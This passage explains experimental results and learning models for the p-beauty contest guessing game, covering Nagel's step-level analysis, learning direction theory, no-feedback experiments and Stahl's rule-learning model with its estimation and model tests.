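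Wang and colleagues also compared the students' levels in the two kinds of game. The students' choices in the guessing game and the extreme 11–20 game were unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Levels taken from their messages had a correlation of about 0.26 or 0.27, depending on whether the researchers used the lowest or highest level each message allowed. Neither of the message-based correlations is significant at the 5% level, but both suggest that some of the instability in earlier studies comes from inferring levels from choices, which depend on what each step costs as well as on how far the player has thought.

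## Step rules in later rounds

By the second round players have seen how the others guess, so 50 is no longer a sensible place to start. Nagel keeps the step rule for the later rounds and changes only the reference point, which becomes the average of the previous round. If that average is r, a player who takes k steps guesses

r × p^k.

A player who takes one step expects the others to repeat last round's average and responds to that. Economists call this Cournot behaviour, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose 1838 model of competing firms uses the same assumption. A player who takes two steps expects the others to take one, and so allows for their having seen the results too.

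In the first session with p = 1/2, the four averages were 23.7, 10.9, 5.3 and 8.1.

| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | 23.7 | 10.9 | 5.3 |
| Step 1 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Step 2 | 5.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Step 3 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Actual average | 10.9 | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| Actual median | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Target | 5.5 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

In rounds 2 and 3 the average was close to step 1, so the target was close to step 2, as in the first round. A player who took two steps would have guessed 5.9 in round 2, when the target was 5.5, and would have matched the round 3 target almost exactly.

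The pattern did not hold in round 4. The average rose although the median fell, so a few players must have chosen high numbers. A two-step guess of 1.3 was far below the target. The change was more extreme in the second session, where the average rose from 3.8 to 13.0 while the median fell from 3.3 to 0.57. Nagel suspects that paying only the winner leads some subjects to make unreasonable choices. With John Duffy, she ran a version in which the target was p times the median, because a few high guesses hardly affect the median. First-round guesses did not differ significantly from those in the usual game, and fourth-round guesses were slightly lower.

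### Guesses in rounds 2 to 4

Most subjects lowered their guess from one round to the next. They did so in 135 of 144 cases when p was 1/2 and in 163 of 201 when p was 2/3.

The value of p also affected how fast guesses fell. If everybody took exactly one step each round, fourth-round guesses would be p³ times first-round guesses, or 12.5% for p = 1/2 and 29.6% for p = 2/3. In the three sessions with p = 1/2, the fourth-round medians were 12%, 2% and 2% of the first-round medians. In the four sessions with p = 2/3, they were between 9% and 30%. The medians fell faster when p was 1/2, a difference significant at the 5% level, but the averages did not fall significantly faster, probably because of the few high guesses.

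However, when Nagel drew the same kind of neighbourhoods around the new steps, guesses were not significantly more frequent inside them than in the gaps. The steps are hard to see at this scale, since by round 4 with p = 1/2 the range of guesses closest to step 2 was on average only 0.7 wide. Subjects also seem to have calculated less. Fewer of their comments contained exact calculations than in the first round, and most mentioned only that the average would fall. Clusters of guesses around the steps were the main evidence for step reasoning in the first round, so the later rounds support only the weaker claim that players guess some rough fraction of the last average.

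To see which fraction was most common, Nagel removed the gaps between steps and assigned every guess below the last average to the nearest step. Step k covers the range from r × p^(k + 1/2) to r × p^(k − 1/2). Because every guess below the average fits some step, this classification measures how deep the guesses were but does not test whether players reason in steps.

| | p = 1/2, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | p = 2/3, round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
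|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the last average | 10% | 6% | 8% | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| Step 0 | 2% | 4% | 4% | 15% | 8% | 3% |
| Step 1 | 27% | 13% | 15% | 21% | 16% | 10% |
| Step 2 | 31% | 60% | 29% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Step 3 | 25% | 13% | 23% | 12% | 18% | 25% |
| Higher steps | 4% | 4% | 21% | 8% | 2% | 8% |

Step 2 was the most common class in every round for both values of p. Nagel concludes that depth of reasoning does not increase with experience. Guesses fall because the reference point falls, and most players never go beyond two steps.

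That conclusion is right about the most common class, but some players, though not a majority, did go deeper by the last round. With p = 2/3, the share of guesses above the average or at steps 0 and 1 fell from 49% in round 2 to 19% in round 4, while the share at step 3 or beyond rose from 19% to 33%. With p = 1/2, the share at step 3 or beyond fell from 29% in round 2 to 17% in round 3, then rose to 44% in round 4. In Nagel's tests, guesses were not significantly below p times the previous round's average in rounds 2 and 3, but in round 4 they were in six of the seven sessions.

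The number of steps also depends on where the count starts. Players saw both the last average and the last target, and could have started from either. The target is already p times the average, so counting from the target lowers every step count by one, as Nagel points out. The choice of starting point does not affect whether depth rises from round to round, but it means that "two steps" in a later round may not involve the same amount of thought as "two steps" in the first round.

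Using two steps also became less successful as the game went on. Based on the session averages, the target fell within the step-2 range in six of the seven sessions in round 2, three in round 3 and none in round 4. (Nagel's text gives at least five of seven for each of the first three rounds.) In four sessions, the round-4 target was at step 3 or 4, so players who used two steps guessed too high. In another two, high guesses by other players pushed the target well above step 2.

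With p = 4/3, there is little for the step rule to explain after the first round. Two steps from the average of 60.12 come to 107, above the limit, and 100 was already the best choice in round 2. Only 16% of subjects chose it then, but 59% did in round 3 and 68% in round 4. Some of the others wrote that they were trying to bring the average down again, or that a share of the prize was too small to bother with the obvious answer; about ten winners in a group split 20 marks, or 2 marks each. Players can learn the best choice by looking back at one round because it stays at 100, whereas with p below 1 it keeps moving and they have to predict how far.

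Players in the same group may also come to resemble one another. *Cognitive mechanisms for human flocking dynamics* (2015) reanalysed the guesses from Nagel's seven sessions with p below 1 and from the 55 groups of Ho and colleagues. Guesses get closer together simply because they approach 0. When p is 2/3, one and two steps from 50 are 11 apart, but one and two steps from 5 are only 1.1 apart. The reanalysis corrected for this by measuring guesses against the previous round's winning number, and still found that guesses, and the rates at which they changed, clustered more over the rounds. This is compatible with Nagel's result, since a group can cluster around a number that is not one of the predicted steps.

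### Learning direction theory

Nagel preferred an explanation that Reinhard Selten and Joachim Buchta had called learning direction theory. After each round, players see whether a higher or lower choice would have done better and move in that direction, without calculating a best response. The theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

In the guessing game, moving in the right direction can't simply mean raising or lowering the guess, because the target itself keeps falling. Nagel therefore applied the theory to an adjustment factor, which is the player's guess divided by the previous round's average. If x_t is the guess in round t and m_t the average, the factor is

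a_t = x_t / m_(t−1),

with 50 in place of the missing average in round 1. Looking back, the factor that would have hit the target is

a*_t = p × m_t / m_(t−1).

A player should lower their factor in the next round if it was above a*_t and raise it if it was below.

In the first session with p = 1/2, the first-round target was 11.85, so the best factor was 11.85/50, or 0.24. A player who guessed 20 had a factor of 0.4. The theory predicts that this player will use a factor below 0.4 in round 2, which means a guess below 9.5. A player who guessed 5 had a factor of 0.1 and is predicted to raise it, which means a guess above 2.4. A second-round guess of 4 would fit this prediction even though it is lower than 5.

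The factor is p raised to the number of steps, so with p = 1/2, a factor of 0.25 is two steps and 0.125 is three. Players who always take the same number of steps keep the same factor. Players who follow learning direction theory take more steps after guessing too high and fewer after guessing too low. This would explain why the most common number of steps stays around two, since players who take too many then take fewer.

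Nagel left out players who had just won a prize because there were too few of them. Among the rest, learning direction theory correctly predicted the direction of 73% of changes in factors on average, with a range of 67% to 78% across sessions. She compared this with the prediction that factors fall whatever a player has experienced, as they would if depth of reasoning were growing. That prediction was right for 58% of changes on average, with a range of 51% to 69%. Learning direction theory did better in all seven sessions.

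The comparison favours the theory over steadily growing depth, but it does not show that players learn from their mistakes. Suppose players learn nothing and each draws a new factor at random every round from the same distribution. A player who draws a high factor will probably draw a lower one next time, as the theory predicts. The theory would then be right 75% of the time if half the players guess above the target, and 71% of the time if 70% do. The observed rate is 73%. Real players are surely more consistent than random draws, so part of the 73% may still come from learning. Measuring how much requires a model that also predicts the size of the changes, and Dale Stahl tested direction learning in this way on the same data.

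### Adaptive and sophisticated players

Ho and colleagues could follow learning for longer because their groups of three and seven played ten rounds. Their learning model has adaptive players, who predict the others' average from past targets, and sophisticated players, who predict what the adaptive players will do.

If w_(t−1) is the last target, w_(t−2) the one before it, and so on, an adaptive player expects the others to average

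B_t = β_1 × w_(t−1) + β_2 × w_(t−2) + …

The weights β measure how much each past round counts. In a large group, an adaptive player guesses p × B_t, and a sophisticated player, who expects the others to guess that, guesses p² × B_t.

The step rule is a special case of this model. The last target is p times the last average, so an adaptive player who puts a weight of 1 on it and ignores earlier rounds guesses p² times the last average. This guess is Nagel's step 2, and the sophisticated player's guess is step 3. If the weight is 1/p instead, the adaptive player takes one step from the last average. Targets were higher in earlier rounds, so a player who also gives those rounds some weight guesses higher than one who looks only at the last round.

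Before round 3 of the session with p = 1/2, players had seen targets of 11.85 and 5.45. With illustrative weights of 0.3 on the first and 0.7 on the second, adaptive players expect an average of 7.4 and guess 3.7, and sophisticated players guess 1.8. The actual target was 2.7. A group with both kinds of player could therefore stay near the observed path without either kind always winning.

According to Ho and colleagues, about 70% of subjects fitted the weighted-sum rule. This supports the view that most players look back at past rounds and few try to outthink those who do. It is weaker evidence of how many steps people take, because the rule's weights are free parameters. Weights of 1 and 1/p on the last target describe different depths of reasoning in Nagel's terms, but both count as adaptive here.

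Group size and experience both affected how close play came to equilibrium. Groups of seven got closer to it than groups of three. This can't be because players allowed for their own effect on the target, since that effect is larger in small groups and would have pushed the groups of three closer to equilibrium. The difference may have more to do with single bad guesses, which can mislead adaptive players far more in a small group. If one player guesses 90 and everyone else guesses 10, the average is 36.7 in a group of three and 21.4 in a group of seven.

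Subjects who had already played ten rounds with another value of p began the new game no closer to equilibrium than beginners did, but they then converged faster. They had apparently learned something about how such games develop, though not enough to guess differently before seeing any results.

### Playing without feedback

In all these experiments, players saw the results after every round, so it is hard to tell whether their guesses fell because they reacted to the results or because they had more time to think. Weber (2003), in *'Learning' with no feedback in a competitive guessing game*, separated the two explanations by having people play ten rounds without seeing any results until the end.

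If players only react to results, their average guess should not change when they repeat the game without seeing the results. A player who does not know the last average cannot correct an adjustment factor, and an adaptive player who does not know past targets has nothing to add up. When the game was played this way, first-round guesses were much like those in the ordinary game, but by the tenth round the average had fallen significantly, though less than it does when players see the results. Thinking, or something else that repetition brings about, therefore accounts for part of the usual fall, and results account for the rest.

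When players get no feedback, they have no new average to start from, so the reference point remains 50 and lower guesses have to count as more steps. Runco (2012), in *Estimating depth of reasoning in a repeated guessing game with no feedback*, classified Weber's players this way. He fitted mixture models with the EM algorithm, assigned each player to a level in every round, and counted how many moved from each level to each other level in the next round.

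Most players stayed at the same level or moved up by one or two. Players at levels 0 and 1 were more likely to move up than players at levels 2 and 3. In some versions of the model, players at the highest levels had a fairly large chance of dropping to a lower level. Runco concludes that depth of reasoning increases in small steps as people repeat the task.

Some of these movements would appear even if nobody learned anything. A player at level 0 can only stay or move up, and a player at the highest level can only stay or move down, so random classification errors would produce both patterns. Such errors are likely with only one guess per player per round. But they can't explain why guesses fell on average, so the general rise in levels is better evidence of learning than the differences between levels.

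Runco's conclusion seems to contradict Nagel's, but the two may describe the same kind of thinking. Suppose a player guesses 22.2 in the first round with p = 2/3, which is two steps from 50. Before the second round, the player imagines that the average was 33.3, takes two steps from there, and guesses 14.8. That guess is three steps from 50 but only two from the average the player has in mind. Without feedback, players don't know the last average, so their guesses can't show whether they are reasoning further or starting from a lower number.

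Players in Weber's experiment might also lower their guesses because they expect others to lower theirs. The New York University students who guessed against numbers chosen days earlier could not have had this reason, yet those who weren't naive still lowered their guesses, so some of the fall must come from people reconsidering the problem.

People also seem to retain lessons better when they work them out in this way. *Meaningful learning and transfer of learning in games played repeatedly without feedback* (2010) found that players who got no feedback learned iterated dominance and used it in new games with a similar structure. Players who got feedback in the first game usually didn't carry the lesson over. This is consistent with the behavior of Ho and colleagues' experienced subjects, who had seen results in every round of their first game and started the second no closer to equilibrium.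 A player who sees the average every round can follow it down without working out why it falls.

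## Learning which rule to use

Players who see the results of each round can learn which step rule works, as well as which numbers to expect. Stahl (1996), in *Boundedly Rational Rule Learning in a Guessing Game*, built a model of rule learning and fitted it to the guesses of the 115 students in Nagel's sessions with p below 1. The model relies on the law of effect, a principle from psychology that people repeat behaviour that has worked well.

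In Stahl's model, players choose among rules rather than numbers, and move towards the rules that would have come closest to recent targets. Repeating a number that won an earlier round would work badly, because the target keeps falling. But a player who wins by guessing a quarter of the last average can use the same rule again, and it may keep working as the guesses fall.

### Four rules with errors

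The rules are Nagel's steps 0 to 3, counted from 50 in the first round and from the last average after that. Players miss the number that step k predicts, m_k, by varying amounts, so each rule produces a normal distribution of guesses around m_k, truncated at 0 and 100. For steps 1 to 3, the standard deviation is

σ_k = s₁ + r₁ × θ × m_k, where θ = (1 − p)/(1 + p).

The fixed part of the standard deviation, s₁, matters only when guesses are very small. The other part shrinks along with the guesses, and θ adjusts it for the distance between steps. If r₁ were 1 and s₁ were 0, the point one standard deviation below the centre of one step would also be one standard deviation above the centre of the next. Stahl estimates r₁ at 0.947, so neighbouring rules overlap a good deal. Step 0 has its own standard deviation, r₀ × m₀, with r₀ estimated at 0.517.

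| First round | Centre, p = 1/2 | Standard deviation | Centre, p = 2/3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 50 | 25.8 | 50 | 25.8 |
| Step 1 | 25 | 8.0 | 33.3 | 6.4 |
| Step 2 | 12.5 | 4.1 | 22.2 | 4.3 |
| Step 3 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |

Over a quarter of step 0's first-round guesses fall below 24 or above 76, so step 0 covers people who guess almost anything as well as those who choose 50.

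### Propensities and dispositions

A propensity is the weight a player puts on one rule. Players choose among the four rules by logit response, with propensities in place of payoffs. If the propensities are w₀, w₁, w₂ and w₃, the probability of using step j is

exp(w_j) / [exp(w₀) + exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + exp(w₃)].

A player's disposition is their initial propensities for the rules. Each player makes only four guesses, which is too few to estimate a separate disposition for everyone, so the model allows only four possible dispositions, one for each rule. For example, a player disposed to step 2 starts with a propensity of µ for step 2 and 0 for the other rules.

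The estimate of µ is 3.154, so exp(µ) is 23.4. In the first round, a player therefore uses the favoured rule with probability 23.4/26.4, or 89%, and each of the others with probability 3.8%. These small probabilities matter because under many learning processes, including Bayesian updating, a player can never take up a rule that starts with a probability of zero.

Several subjects chose 100 in rounds 3 and 4, which no step rule can explain. Stahl suspects they cared more about annoying the others than about winning. To allow for such guesses, the model includes a fifth type of player, who is equally likely to pick any number from 0 to 100 in every round and never learns.

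### Updating the propensities

After each round, every propensity changes according to

w_j(t) = β₀ × w_j(t − 1) + β₁ × g_j(t − 1),

where g_j(t − 1) is the density that rule j gave to the target of round t − 1. A rule's chance of producing the winning number is roughly proportional to this density. A rule centred on the target gains the most, and a nearby rule gains something too.

β₀ measures how much of their old propensities players keep. If it is below 1, the old propensities fade, and without new results a player would end up using all four rules equally often. β₁ measures how strongly players respond to the latest result.

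Stahl at first gave g a different standard deviation from that of the guesses, because players might judge a rule more or less strictly than they carry it out. The three extra parameters raised the log-likelihood only from 301.9 to 304.5, which is not a significant improvement (p = 0.16), so the final model uses the same standard deviations for both.

The update depends only on the averages that everybody saw, not on a player's own guesses or winnings, so two players with the same disposition in the same session always have the same propensities. This differs from the usual law of effect, in which people repeat what they themselves have done successfully. The update also requires players to work out how well all four rules would have done, including rules they have never used. The subjects had the figures they needed on the blackboard, but the model does not explain why someone who began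 at step 0, with no real understanding of the game, would make these comparisons.

### The first session, round by round

In the first session with p = 1/2, the first-round average was 23.7 and the target was 11.85. The step 2 choice is 12.5, so it came closest. The table uses Stahl's estimates (β₀ = 0.604 and β₁ = 0.172) to show how this result changes the propensities of a player disposed to step 0.

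| Rule | Density at the target | β₀ × old propensity | β₁ × density | New propensity | Probability in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 2.00 | 49% |
| Step 1 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Step 2 | 9.66 | 0 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 35% |
| Step 3 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7% |

One result raises this player's probability of using step 2 from 4% to 35%. The probability rises to 33% for a player disposed to step 1, and only from 89% to 91% for a player disposed to step 2.

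These densities are for guesses on a scale from 0 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, every density would be a hundred times smaller. Step 2 would then gain 0.017 instead of 1.66, and the player would learn almost nothing unless β₁ were a hundred times larger. The published probabilities match only the scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of scale may explain why Marian, Coman and Bartha (2011) could not match the average guesses in Nagel's sessions when they simulated the model in *Learning to Play the Guessing Game*. They blamed the logit formula for flattening the differences between propensities. They got closer by replacing the formula and raising β₁ to equal β₀, which would partly make up for densities that were too small. Their simulation also differed from Stahl's because it chose each guess by generating 100 random numbers and keeping the one with the highest density, instead of first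 drawing a rule and then drawing a guess from it.

### Rescaling the later rounds

Guesses fall and their distributions narrow from round to round, so the densities in the last round are much larger than those in the first. Stahl therefore multiplied every guess in round t by 50 divided by the average guess in round t − 1. With p = 1/2, the four rules' target guesses are then 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 in every round.

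Rescaling matters for learning because the gain a rule receives is itself a density. Without rescaling, the third-round target in the first session would have 4.6 times as much effect on the propensities, simply because the numbers were smaller. Stahl's reason for rescaling was that fourth-round guesses would otherwise have too much influence on the estimates. That reason isn't sufficient, because multiplying all the densities in a round by the same known number only adds a constant to the log-likelihood and doesn't change the best-fitting parameters.

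The second-round average in this session was 10.9, so the target was 5.45, or 11.5 when multiplied by 50/23.7. Step 2 came closest again. For the player disposed to step 0, the propensity for step 2 rises to 2.58, with 1.00 carried over from the previous round and 1.58 new. This player now uses step 2 with a probability of 68%, which rises to 80% after the third round.

Other sessions differed. In the second session, the third-round target was 1.9, or 7.9 after rescaling, which is closer to step 3 than to step 2, so the model moves many players to step 3 in the last round. The table compares the model's probabilities with the median guesses Nagel reported.

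| Session | p | Step 2 in round 4 | Step 3 in round 4 | Median guess | Probability that a player disposed to step 0 uses step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2 | 5% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 66% |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 62% |
| 4 | 2/3 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 5% |
| 5 | 2/3 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 2/3 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 8 | 8% |
| 7 | 2/3 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 8 | 6% |

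In sessions 2, 3 and 5, where the model shifts players to step 3, the median guess was closer to step 3. In the other four it was closer to step 2 or higher. Stahl had fitted the model to these same guesses, so the match is not a true forecast. But one set of parameters produces all seven patterns, and the probabilities for round 4 depend only on the averages of the first three rounds.

The match is poorest in the first session, where the fitted model implies a median of about 1.4 and the actual median was 2. Stahl also fitted the model to each session separately, and the first was the only one that differed significantly from the pooled data.

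These shifts explain why Stahl found strong support for increasing depth of reasoning, although the most common step in Nagel's analysis stayed at 2. In the rule-learning model, players who begin at step 0 or 1 move up to step 2, and some go on to step 3. Step 3 did badly in the early rounds because many players were still at steps 0 and 1, so few had a reason to adopt it until those players moved up.

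### The likelihood of four guesses

In the model, a player's disposition never changes, but the rule can change every round. Let φ_kj(t) be the probability that a player disposed to step k uses step j in round t, and let f_j be the density of guesses under step j. The density of the player's guess x_t is

q_k(t) = φ_k0(t) f₀(x_t) + φ_k1(t) f₁(x_t) + φ_k2(t) f₂(x_t) + φ_k3(t) f₃(x_t).

The density of all four guesses is the product over the rounds:

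P_k = q_k(1) × q_k(2) × q_k(3) × q_k(4).

For the random type, each guess has a density of 1/100 on the original scale. If α_k is the share of players disposed to step k and α_R the share of random players, the density of one player's guesses is

P = α_R P_R + α₀ P₀ + α₁ P₁ + α₂ P₂ + α₃ P₃.

The log-likelihood is the sum of log P over all players.

Suppose a player in the first session guessed 50 in round 1 and 6 in round 2. The first guess fits step 0, and the second is almost exactly step 2 (5.9). Given these two guesses and the estimated shares, the probability that the player began with a disposition to step 0 is nearly 90%. The model attributes the drop to learning, since players with this disposition already use step 2 about a third of the time in round 2. If players never changed rules, the guess of 6 would have to be a large error by a step-0 player aiming at 23.7.

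The model has ten free parameters: µ, β₀, β₁, the three error parameters and four of the five shares, since the shares must add up to 1. Stahl maximised the log-likelihood with the Nelder–Mead simplex method, which repeatedly tries new combinations of parameter values and moves away from the worst. This method is slower than some alternatives but needs only the value of the log-likelihood at each point. Stahl started the search from several points to guard against local maxima.

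### The estimates

| | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random type | 5.7% | 1.5% to 11.2% |
| Disposed to step 0 | 41.5% | 27.5% to 55.2% |
| Disposed to step 1 | 21.1% | 8.4% to 33.8% |
| Disposed to step 2 | 27.9% | 14.8% to 40.4% |
| Disposed to step 3 | 3.8% | 0% to 11.8% |
| µ, strength of the disposition | 3.154 | 2.015 to 6.237 |
| β₀, weight on old propensities | 0.604 | 0.339 to 0.863 |
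| β₁, weight on the latest result | 0.172 | 0.120 to 0.255 |
| r₀, error at step 0 | 0.517 | 0.409 to 0.661 |
| r₁, proportional error at steps 1 to 3 | 0.947 | 0.718 to 1.147 |
| s₁, fixed error at steps 1 to 3 | 0.136 | 0 to 0.481 |

The largest group, at 41.5%, is disposed to step 0. That rule is so wide that the figure doesn't measure how many people chose numbers near 50. It is closer in meaning to the random share in the mixtures for first-round guesses. The random type and step 0 make up 47% here, compared with random shares of 34% and 50% in the two mixtures fitted to a laboratory group of mostly the same students.

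Initial preferences fade quickly. With β₀ at 0.604, 22% of the original propensity is left by the fourth round. The strength of the initial preference is much less certain. The interval for µ corresponds to players using their favoured rule between 71% and 99% of the time in the first round.

Players' starting dispositions still affect their earnings, because four rounds of learning do not make up for a poor start. When Stahl simulated the experiment 100,000 times with the estimated parameters, players disposed to step 2 won an average of 0.37 prizes over the four rounds, compared with 0.24 for step 1, 0.21 for step 3, 0.19 for step 0 and 0.05 for the random type.

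When Stahl fitted the two values of p separately, the share of players disposed to step 0 was 32% for p = 1/2 and 52% for p = 2/3, while the share disposed to step 2 fell from 38% to 20%. The separate fits raise the combined log-likelihood by about 6 points, which is not significant for ten extra parameters. The data therefore don't show that dispositions depend on p, but the samples of 48 and 67 students are too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

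To check the fit, Stahl used all four of each student's guesses to calculate the probability that the student had each disposition, as in the example of the player who guessed 50 and then 6. These probabilities mean little for any one student, so Stahl used them as weights to calculate each disposition's average adjustment factor (the guess divided by the previous average) in each round. Two of the 32 averages differed from the model's predictions at the 1% level. Stahl concluded that the model fits well, although two or more such differences would arise by chance only 4.1% of the time if the tests were independent.

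The model gives everyone the same β₀ and β₁, because four rounds are too few to estimate how quickly different people learn. A follow-up, *Rule Learning in Symmetric Normal-Form Games*, used two runs of 15 rounds with a different kind of game, in which players chose among five options. It also found evidence of rule learning and of differences between individuals.

### Confidence intervals from simulated players

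The usual confidence intervals assume that estimates vary from sample to sample according to a normal distribution. This is a poor assumption for a share near 0, which can't vary equally in both directions. Stahl used a bootstrap instead, which measures how much the estimates vary by fitting the model to simulated data:

1. Draw a type for each simulated player, using the estimated shares.
2. For the first round, draw a rule from each player's initial probabilities, then draw a guess from that rule's distribution. Random players draw any number from 0 to 100.
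3. Calculate the average and the target in each simulated group, update the propensities and draw the guesses for the next round. Repeat until round 4.
4. Fit the model to the simulated guesses and record the estimates.
5. Repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. For each parameter, sort the 1,000 estimates and remove the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

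The simulated sessions had the same sizes and values of p as the real ones. Guesses evolve separately in each simulated group, so the intervals also reflect the chance that a few high guesses raise a group's average and change what its members learn.

### Testing for a share of zero

The interval for step 3 includes 0, so it may be that no players start with that disposition. To test this, Stahl refitted the model without the disposition but left the rule available to everyone. The likelihood-ratio statistic, twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods, was 1.320. Researchers normally compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% critical value is 3.84.

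That comparison is valid only if the estimate can fall on either side of the true value, but a share cannot be negative. If no players are disposed to step 3, the estimated share will still be slightly positive by chance in about half of all large samples. In the other half, the best-fitting share would be negative if that were possible, so the estimate is 0. The two fitted models are then identical and the statistic is exactly 0.

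*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2022) reviews this problem and its solutions. In the simplest case, the statistic is 0 half the time and follows the chi-squared distribution the other half. The 5% critical value then falls to 2.71, so a researcher who uses 3.84 will too often miss a type that exists.

Tests for an extra type in a mixture often have a further difficulty. If the type's share is 0, its centre and spread don't affect the data, so the data can't determine them. This doesn't happen here, because the disposition to step 3 has no parameters of its own apart from its share.

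Stahl simulated 1,000 data sets from the model without the step-3 disposition, fitted both models to each one and calculated the statistic. The 5% critical value from these simulations was 2.844, close to the theoretical 2.71. The observed statistic of 1.320 had a p-value of 0.262, so the share of step-3 players is not significantly different from 0. The theoretical distribution would have given a p-value of about 0.125, which is also not significant at the 5% level.

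*Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) describes a similar procedure that the statistician Geoffrey McLachlan proposed in 1987 for choosing the number of types in a mixture. According to the paper, the test is biased because the researcher simulates data from parameters estimated on the same sample. The bias may disappear in large samples. *Bootstrap Likelihood Ratio Tests* (Tuvaandorj, 2026) shows that the procedure gives valid tests for one additional type under suitable conditions, but can fail if another parameter is at the edge of its range.

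In Stahl's model, the fixed error s₁ is probably above 0, even though its confidence interval begins at 0. Removing it gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 14.8, which is far too high to be due to chance. Stahl notes that the likelihood-ratio test is more powerful because an interval for one parameter ignores how the others vary with it.

The interval for step 3, from 0% to 11.8%, is less trustworthy than the test. According to *Uniformly Valid Inference Under Interactive and High-Dimensional Constraints* (2026), the standard bootstrap can give wrong results even in large samples when the true value is at the edge of its range. Lee, Bhattacharya and Subba Rao (2026), in *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters*, show that a parameter at or near its limit also changes the distribution of the other estimates, including those with no limits of their own. The intervals for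 the other shares may therefore be somewhat inaccurate too.

A larger experiment would help more than a better test. In the fitted model, about 7% of players use step 3 in the first round, or about eight of the 115 students. Only half of them are disposed to use it, and the rest have other dispositions and happen to use it once. Four students are too few to show whether anyone starts the game with a preference for step 3.

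## How rule learning fares against other models

A model with ten parameters will usually fit well, so the estimates mean little until other models have been fitted to the same data. Stahl fitted eight rival models to the same 460 guesses. Each includes the type who guesses at random, so that a few wild choices cannot ruin its fit.

| Model | What players do | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
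| Rule learning | Start with a preference for one step rule and move towards rules that would have done well | 10 | 301.9 |
| One shared disposition | Learn in the same way, but all start with the same preferences | 9 | 294.6 |
| Bayesian updating, free weights | Judge each rule by the logarithm of the density it gave to the target, with estimated weights on old and new evidence | 10 | 293.3 |
| Bayesian updating | Do the same, but give all evidence full weight, as Bayes' theorem requires | 8 | 281.0 |
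| Direction learning | Start at one of four steps, then move their adjustment factor part of the way towards the best one | 10 | 267.7 |
| Fixed rules | Keep their first preferences whatever the results | 8 | 263.2 |
| Two-lag forecasting | Predict the next average from the last two and multiply by p | 5 | 216.8 |
| Ratio forecasting | Predict that the average will go on falling at its recent rate and multiply by p | 4 | 190.1 |
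| Simple adaptation | Multiply the last average by p, perhaps leaning towards their own last guess | 4 | 115.4 |

(Most of the parameter counts follow from the descriptions of the models. For the shared disposition the paper gives eight, but the description implies nine.)

The log-likelihoods are positive because guesses are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where a density can be greater than 1. Only the differences between models matter. Rule learning's log-likelihood is 7.3 higher than the shared disposition's. Averaged over 115 players, this means that rule learning gives a typical player's four guesses a density about 7% higher. The density under rule learning is also 35% higher than under direction learning and five times as high as under simple adaptation.

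The bottom three models do worse partly because of how they treat the first round, before any learning has taken place. They put everyone except the random players at step 1, so they cannot produce the guesses near 12.5 or 22.2. Ratio forecasting is quite a sensible way to play in later rounds. In the first session the average fell from the assumed 50 to 23.7, and a player who expected the same proportional fall again would have guessed 5.6 in round 2, when the target was 5.5. But the model has all players make the same forecast, so it can treat their disagreement only as error.

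### Tests between nested models

One model is nested in another if fixing some of the larger model's parameters produces the smaller one. The likelihood-ratio test then applies, with one degree of freedom for each parameter fixed.

The fixed-rules model is rule learning with β₀, the weight on old propensities, set to 1 and β₁, the weight on the latest result, set to 0. Twice the log-likelihood gap between the two models is 77.4, and the 5% critical value for two parameters is 6.0, so the data clearly reject the fixed-rules model.

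Players in the fixed-rules model still switch rules, but at random. In every round, they use their favourite rule 67% of the time and each of the others 11% of the time. When Stahl also made each player keep one rule throughout, the log-likelihood fell from 263.2 to 224.4, a drop about as large as the one from removing learning. Much of rule learning's advantage over a model in which everybody has a fixed number of steps therefore comes from allowing players to be inconsistent. Such inconsistency also fits the evidence that people's levels vary between games.

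Simple adaptation restricts the model more drastically, allowing only step 1 and no switching. Its statistic does not exactly follow a chi-squared distribution, because the restriction requires an infinitely strong preference and shares of zero, but the gap of 187 points is too large for this to matter.

### Why Bayesian players learn too fast

In the Bayesian model, a player's probability of using a rule is the probability that the rule is the best one, given the targets so far. After each new target, the model multiplies the old probability by the density the rule gave to that target. It doesn't discount older evidence, so evidence for the same rule accumulates quickly.

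Take a player in the first session who favours step 0. With the starting probabilities and error widths of the rule-learning model, the two versions of this player compare as follows:

| Probability of using step 2 | Rule learning | Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Round 2 | 35% | 40% |
| Round 3 | 68% | 91% |

Players updated their probabilities more slowly than Bayes' theorem requires. With free weights, Stahl estimated 0.41 for the old probabilities and 0.72 for the latest result, where a Bayesian would use 1 for both. Twice the difference in log-likelihood between the free-weight and Bayesian versions is 24.6, and a value that large would arise by chance about five times in a million if the players were Bayesian.

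Stahl let the Bayesian model's old probabilities fade after round 1 but not after later rounds, in case people experiment in the first round and their first guesses misrepresent what they believe. The change did not help, because the best estimate was no fading at all.

### Tests between models that are not nested

Direction learning is not a special case of rule learning, so a chi-squared test does not apply to the gap between them. If rule learning is flexible enough to imitate direction learning, a 34-point lead might be normal even when direction learning is true. Stahl checked this with a Monte Carlo simulation much like the one that tested the step-3 disposition. He simulated 1,000 experiments from direction learning's estimated parameters, fitted both models to each one and recorded how far rule learning was ahead. The test rejects direction learning if rule learning's lead in the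 real data is larger than nearly all the simulated leads.

| Rival assumed true | Real lead of rule learning | 95% of simulated leads were below | Largest simulated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
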